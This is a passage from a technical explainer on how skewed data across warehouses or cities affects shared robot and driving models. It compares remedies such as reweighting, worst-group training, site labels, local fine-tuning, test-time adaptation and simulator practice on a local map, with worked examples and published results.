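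The formula assumes that both clients supply the same amount of data. With a 90% and a 10% share, the link falls to about 0.14, mainly because the measure averages over recordings that come mostly from the larger client. The small client's bins still appear only with its own goods, so the lower value doesn't show that skew weakens the shortcut.

More clients don't necessarily help. When Xing and colleagues went from 2 viewpoints to 10 in simulation but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success with swapped pairings fell to zero. By contrast, the models in the study of 32 places still worked in new places even though every training place had its own object, probably because each model had only one task and so couldn't learn to choose a task from the background. An arm that always picks the next item is closer to those single-task models, while one that follows different packing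 instructions for different clients is closer to the case Xing and colleagues tested.

### Ninety-six robots in one place

*Learning from Fleet Experience* is the closest of these studies to a commercial fleet, but all its robots were at one site, so it has no results by site. It shows what can happen when one robot supplies all the new data. Before the robots practised on their own, the team trained the model on corrections from human operators. The table gives success rates on two test robots that supplied no data.

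| Task | Before corrections | Corrections from 1 robot | Corrections from 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% |
| Stool assembly | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% |
| Clothes folding | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
| Flower arranging | 35.8% | 85.8% | 90.8% |

Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so one robot also supplied less data than four. But a shortage of new data alone shouldn't make a model so much worse than it was before. The team suggests the model may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The other two tasks improved even with a single robot, so narrow data can make a model worse but doesn't always.

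An average can hide differences even between two robots of the same type. After training on corrections from eight robots, the model charged the phone in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. After 16 robots had practised on their own, it succeeded in 58 and 59 of 60 trials. More experience nearly eliminated the difference, but it might not do so between two warehouses with different goods.

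In the 96-robot run, each robot completed between 45 and 222 of the 9,834 attempts. Even the most uneven split that fits these figures gives an effective number of about 58 robots, so no robot dominated the attempts the way one source dominates NAVSIM. The successes may have been less evenly spread than the attempts, since some robots succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most of theirs.

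The method copies only successful attempts, so poor performance at a small client makes the skew worse. Suppose the client supplies 10% of all attempts, but its robots succeed only half the time while robots elsewhere succeed 98% of the time. The client then supplies only 5.4% of the successes. The method partly counteracts this by repeating successes that resemble recent failures. In a 16-robot test on phone packing, switching that step off lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

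These experiments make it plausible that a shared picking model would do worse at a small client with unusual goods, but none of them measures how much worse. A supplier could find out by comparing the model's success rate on boxes and bags at each client, then retraining it with a larger share of the small client's recordings and retesting it.

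## Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for a small client or city is to retrain the model with more weight on recordings from there, because this needs no new data. An operator can also give the model its location as an input, adapt a copy of the model to the site, or train it on a map of a city where it has never driven. Which remedy helps depends on why the model performs badly at the small site, and some remedies make it perform worse at the dominant one.

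### Giving the small site more weight

Training software draws recordings from the pool at random, and it can draw from each site with a probability proportional to *p*^α, where *p* is the site's share of the data. With α = 1 the shares stay as they are, with α = 0 every site counts equally, and values in between reduce the skew without removing it. The table shows the effect for 900 clips from site A and 100 from site B.

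| α | B's share of training | Weight of a B clip relative to an A clip | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 | 800 |
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 360 |

The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each clip. For α = 0, that is (900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²), or 3,240,000 / 9,000 = 360. The 1,000 weighted clips are therefore about as reliable as 360 equally weighted clips.

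Raising B's share to a quarter shrinks the effective sample by a fifth, and raising it to a half shrinks it by almost two thirds, so a moderate α is a sensible starting point. In NAVSIM's training set, α = 0.5 would raise Singapore's share from 6.1% to 14.2% and reduce the effective sample from 85,109 scenes to about 64,000. Equal city shares would reduce it to about 36,000.

Reweighting also increases the error at A when the sites need different behaviour and the model can't distinguish them. In the earlier example of negative transfer, vehicles needed a following gap of 2.0 seconds at A and 2.3 at B. With 900 recordings from A and 100 from B, giving the sites equal weight cuts B's squared error to about a third but multiplies A's by 25. The average over all recordings nearly triples, so a team that looks only at the pooled score would reject the change.

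Reweighting can't add variety to the data. If a city has only 100 clips and none of them shows a roundabout, giving those clips more weight won't teach the model how the city's drivers use one. New recordings, perhaps chosen with a method like MOSAIC, can fill such gaps, but they cost money.

### Training for the worst-served site

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an operator can let training find them. Group distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model whose worst site is as good as possible:

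minimise over models the maximum over sites of *Lᵢ*

Here *Lᵢ* is the average loss at site *i*. The software keeps a weight for each site. After each batch of recordings, it multiplies the weight by e^(η*Lᵢ*), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Sites with a high loss gain weight, and the model then trains on the reweighted mix. A small site where the model already does well gets no extra weight, which is an advantage over a fixed α.

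Training to minimize the loss at the worst-performing site suits an operator that doesn't know where its robots will work next year. The average loss over any mix of the known sites can't exceed the loss at the worst one, so reducing that loss lowers the upper limit for every mix. The limit doesn't cover a new city, and on its own it applies only to the recordings used in training.

The method can also give too much weight to a site because its data are noisy. Suppose A needs a gap of 2.0 seconds and B a gap of 4.0, and individual drivers' gaps have a standard deviation of 1 second at A and 2 seconds at B. For a single gap *g*, the expected losses at A and B are (*g* − 2)² + 1 and (*g* − 4)² + 4. The larger of the two is lowest at *g* = 3.75, where both are about 4.06. The model then nearly matches the gap B needs and serves A badly, only because B's drivers are less predictable.

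One solution is to subtract a reference model's loss at each site, so that only the avoidable part counts. If the reference model's loss is 1 at site A and 4 at site B, the answer returns to 3.0 seconds.

### Why a large network can blunt the weights

Giving more weight to recordings from an underrepresented site has no effect once a network is large enough to match every recording exactly, because the error at every site is then zero and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting training examples had a clear effect early in training, but that the effect faded as training continued.

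In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that training for the worst-performing group helped little when networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. When they combined it with early stopping or stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every example, accuracy on that group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and a language task.

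Those were classification tasks, and the problem is probably milder for a model that imitates drivers. People act differently in the same situation, so some error always remains for the weights to act on. A model trained on a very large fleet's data may also see each recording only a few times. The risk is greater when a planner is trained on a small data set for many passes, such as the 110 used for SparseDrive.

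In *Re-Mix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-group idea to robot arms, using it with early stopping to set the share of each data set in a large public collection of robot recordings. Models trained on the resulting mix did 38% better on average than models trained on equal shares, and 32% better than those trained on shares chosen by people. This is good evidence that the mix matters for robots. But those data sets differ in robots and tasks as well as places, so the gain from rebalancing data from one supplier's warehouses could be much smaller.

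### Telling the model where it is

If two sites need different behaviour, a model that can tell them apart doesn't have to compromise. The 2023 planner of Zhu and colleagues, an early example, covers Pittsburgh, Washington, Miami, Austin, Palo Alto, Detroit, Boston, Singapore, Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View.

The network learns a list of 512 values for each of the 11 cities. It combines that list with the camera image to decide how strongly to use each of 512 image features. Several heads do this in parallel, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. Training also includes a term that pushes the mix of heads to be similar for images from the same city and different for images from different cities.

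Together with a similar term for driving commands, this lowered the average L2 error from 1.09 metres to 1.05.

The results for individual cities are more informative. Zhu and colleagues name Mountain View, Palo Alto, Singapore and Phoenix as cities with less data. The table gives the average error in metres for these four and for the other seven. For the last row, the team also trained the planner on unlabelled YouTube videos from each city.

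| Planner | Four cities with less data | Other seven cities |
|---|---|---|
| No location information | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| City-aware design | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| City-aware design and unlabelled video | 1.06 | 0.93 |

The city-aware design helped the seven cities with more data twice as much as the other four. Adding video helped the four more, lowering their error by 0.12 metres, compared with 0.03 in the seven. One would expect both results if the four cities mainly lacked examples. A city number can stop Boston's habits from interfering in Singapore, but the network still needs examples to learn Singapore's habits. With only 11 cities and small differences, the pattern could be partly chance.

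The team also tried a version for operators that can't pool their recordings. In federated learning, each city trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changed parameters to a server, which combines them. Each city's learned list stays in that city. The average error was 0.98 metres, lower than with pooled recordings, but the error was higher in Austin (1.50 metres, compared with 1.16) and Palo Alto (1.54, compared with 1.31). Federated learning might be acceptable to a warehouse client that wants to keep its images private, but it wouldn't address the objection of a client that refuses to help a competitor's robots.

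### Why a city number fails in a new city

The planner has no number for a twelfth city. The operator could add one, but the 512 values it refers to would be arbitrary until the network had trained on recordings from that city. The operator could also reuse Boston's number, which might work if the new city is similar. A company with no left-hand-traffic city on its list would have no suitable number to reuse for London. A new warehouse client may present the same problem, because its packing rule needn't resemble any other client's.

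A more promising remedy is to describe a site by its properties, such as which side of the road traffic drives on, the speed limit and whether drivers may turn right on red. A model that has learned what each property means could handle a new combination of them. But it still needs examples of each property, and a fleet that has worked only in cities that allow right turns on red has no recordings of drivers obeying a ban.

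Written rules can fill some of that gap. Wang and colleagues describe LLaDA, a later system in which a large language model reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. They object that a traffic code doesn't capture how the shape of the roads affects smooth driving. That seems right, but the code could still supply rules such as New York City's ban on turning right on red.

### A local copy of the model

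Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the shared model on B's recordings and install it only on B's robots. The table compares this with the alternatives, again using the gaps of 2.0 and 2.3 seconds. It gives the expected squared error at each site, first with 90 recordings from A and 10 from B, then with 900 and 100.

| Training | A, with 90 | B, with 10 | A, with 900 | B, with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
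| One model, every recording counts equally | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
| One model, both sites count equally | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Separate models | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Model from A, with a fine-tuned copy for B | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The last row is for fine-tuning that starts from the gap learned at A, moves towards the average of B's own recordings and stops at the best point. That point is about halfway with 10 recordings and nine tenths of the way with 100. B then does at least as well as with any of the other methods, and A loses nothing. In practice, the operator doesn't know the best stopping point in advance and has to hold back some of B's recordings to find it.

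The table also shows that B, with 10 recordings, does worst with a separate model, as Singapore did in the NAVSIM experiments. Fine-tuning keeps most of the benefit of pooling and can work with very little local data. Ten labelled American scenes closed most of the gap for the German-trained car detector.

Some local recordings are more useful for fine-tuning than others. Wang and colleagues mention RoCA, a method that selects the most informative ones. They also note that Wayve's model needs local demonstrations mainly where traffic differs distinctly from its training data.

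### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning the shared model on B alone can make it forget what it learned from A. If the operator then sent it to every robot, its predictions at A would get worse. With the more extreme gaps of 2.0 and 4.0 seconds, fully matching B's gap would raise A's squared error from 0.04 to 4. The operator can avoid this by using the fine-tuned model only at B.

But B's own robots can also get worse at handling events that B's recordings lack. If A's recordings include a few hundred ambulances and B's include none, training on B's recordings does nothing to preserve the model's correct response to an ambulance, and changes that suit B's ordinary traffic may disrupt it. A test on B's recordings won't reveal the damage, because it contains no ambulances either.

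An operator can reduce the risk by mixing some of A's recordings into the fine-tuning data, by changing only a few parameters, or by adding a training penalty when the copy's outputs drift from the shared model's. The operator should also test the copy on rare events from the whole fleet. Local copies therefore take a lot of work to maintain, because a company with one for each of 14 cities would have to fine-tune and test all 14 again after every update to the shared model.

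### Adapting while the car drives

A model can also adjust itself on the road, without anyone labelling recordings or retraining it. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* does this with a method called P²-TTA. For SparseDrive, it changes only 7,680 of the planner's 86 million parameters, which scale and shift signals inside the network. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.11% for six planners, but its own counts come to about a tenth of that.) At each new set of images, the method takes four steps:

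1. Measure how uncertain the planner is about the objects it detects, and how far the car's current position is from where the planner predicted it would be one moment earlier.
2. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces both.
3. Limit the change, so that no parameter moves more than 0.005 from its recent average.
4. Recalculate the earlier prediction with the new parameters. Keep them if the prediction improves, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

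All this takes about 18 milliseconds with SparseDrive. The table shows results for the version trained only in Boston. The recovered share is each improvement as a fraction of the gap between that district's L2 error and Boston's, which was 0.61 metres.

| Singapore district | L2 error, before → after | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Collision rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 | 9.9% | 0.51% → 0.47% |
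| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 | 35.6% | 0.45% → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 | 21.3% | 0.10% → 0.06% |

These shares may be too low. If a SparseDrive trained in Singapore had an error of about 0.88 metres there, as estimated earlier, the method would have closed 16%, 89% and 50% of the gap in the three districts. The gains also seem specific to the new city, where the method lowered the error by 5% to 15%. Adapting five planners to ordinary nuScenes images lowered their error by only 1.9% on average.

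A more serious problem with the test is that the cars in nuScenes had human drivers, and the recording continues along the human's path whatever the planner suggests. When P²-TTA compares a prediction with the car's actual position, it therefore learns from a person driving in Singapore, with a short delay. A driverless car goes where its planner sends it, so the same comparison would mostly show how well the car followed its own plan. The results are probably a better guide to test drives with a human at the wheel than to driverless service.

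The team ran a closed-loop test, in which the planner controls a simulated car. On ten routes with heavy image noise, adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners by about 4 to 9 points out of 100. But the test did not include a new city, and where the team had tried several settings for a planner, it reported the best one.

The gains also end with each scene, because the method then resets the parameters and the car starts again from the Boston version. In the noise tests on nuScenes, the method gave no benefit in the first five frames of a scene and made results worse in some scenes. Keeping the changes for longer might help more, but the car would then be driving with an untested version of the model.

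### Practising on a map of the new city

The method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* needs no recordings of local drivers. It is called NOMAD, and its main experiment prepares a Boston planner for Singapore:

1. Train a planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios.
2. Take 3,200 segments of the Singapore map and fill each with invented traffic, eight times over. A simple program chooses a number of vehicles that fits the city's traffic density and places them in lanes. It gives each moving vehicle a speed based on the local limit and a goal about nine seconds ahead.
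3. Let the planner drive every moving vehicle at once. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the score, minus a penalty for abandoning the Boston planner's habits. The penalty is 0.08 × KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the Boston planner and π the new one. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In this form, it grows quickly when the new planner stops using actions that were common in Boston.
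5. Save versions of the planner along the way, and pick one that balances reaching goals against driving like a human.

The practice took 72 hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 chips, which is very cheap compared with sending cars and drivers to another continent.

The penalty in step 4 matters because a planner that practised on the Singapore map without ever imitating people drove much less like a human, even though it reached its goal 99% of the time. Other road users would probably find such a car hard to predict.

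### How much of the gain comes from the city

The table gives the share of attempts in which a vehicle reached its goal in Singapore.

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Boston planner | 42.3% |
| Boston planner, with the Singapore map mirrored | 44.0% |
| Planner trained by imitation on 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55.5% |
| NOMAD, range of selected versions | 87.3% to 94.3% |

The Boston planner succeeded only 55.8% of the time in Boston. Moving to Singapore therefore lowered its success rate by about 14 percentage points, while NOMAD raised it by 45 to 52. Most of that gain must come from turning a weak planner into a good one rather than from undoing the effect of changing cities. A company whose planner already drives well in its home city should expect a smaller improvement.

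Still, the local map mattered. When the planner practised in Boston instead, it improved in Singapore, but its success rate levelled off much lower. Mirroring the map to put traffic on the familiar side helped by less than two points, so left-hand traffic explains little of the loss in this experiment. With NOMAD, the planner mostly learned to stay on Singapore's roads, and failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of attempts to 0.9%.

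Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to the practice brought only a modest further improvement. If that held for a real fleet, a map would provide most of what a planner needs to know about a new city, and the city's small share of the recordings would matter much less than it seems to.

### What the simulator leaves out

NOMAD's simulator has no camera images, so practice in it can't help with unfamiliar signs or glare. It also moves vehicles in small jumps instead of modelling the physics of tyres and brakes, and during practice the vehicles' speed and acceleration became less like those of human drivers.

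The map also doesn't mark kerbside parking, and the adapted planner sometimes drove too cautiously to pass a row of parked cars in time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't convey local customs, such as the Pittsburgh left.

The test was fairly lenient. Scenes typically started with three vehicles, about half of them moving. A vehicle succeeded if it came within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds, and because a collision didn't end the attempt, it could hit something and still succeed. The success rate was lower when the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths instead of reacting, though NOMAD still beat the Boston planner by a wide margin.

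All the Singapore scenarios came from a single district, so the planner practised on much the same roads it later drove in the test. A company that has the map can reasonably prepare this way, but the result is little evidence of how the planner would drive on roads missing from the map. The experiment also took its traffic density and speed limits from recordings of Singapore traffic. A company without recordings would have to get these figures elsewhere, which should be easy. Rough estimates of density worked almost as well, though very wrong ones lowered the success rate.

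### Matching the remedy to the problem

An operator can use three simple tests to find out which problem it has. If adding a site label to the inputs helps B a lot, the sites probably need different behaviour. If B's error still falls when the model is trained on all of B's recordings instead of half, the model has too few examples from B. If a larger model helps B much more than A, the original model was probably too small.

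| Problem at the small site | Remedy | Cost to the dominant site | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | New recordings, unlabelled local video, or a fine-tuned copy | None for a separate copy | The site has no recordings yet |
| The model is too small to learn both sites well | A larger model, reweighting or group-robust training | Higher error with reweighting, little or none with a larger model | The small site's recordings lack variety, or the network fits them all exactly |
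| The same input calls for a different response | A site label, a written rule or the client's name | Little or none | A label fails at a new site, and a rule fails if nobody has written it down |
| Local rates or sizes differ | A correction for local averages, as with car size | None if applied only locally | Nobody knows the local averages |
| The road layout is unfamiliar | Practice in a simulator built from the local map | None for a separate copy | The map is incomplete, or the real problem is in the images |
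| The images look unfamiliar | Self-supervised pretraining, or adaptation while driving | None if the changes stay local | The car has no reliable signal to learn from |
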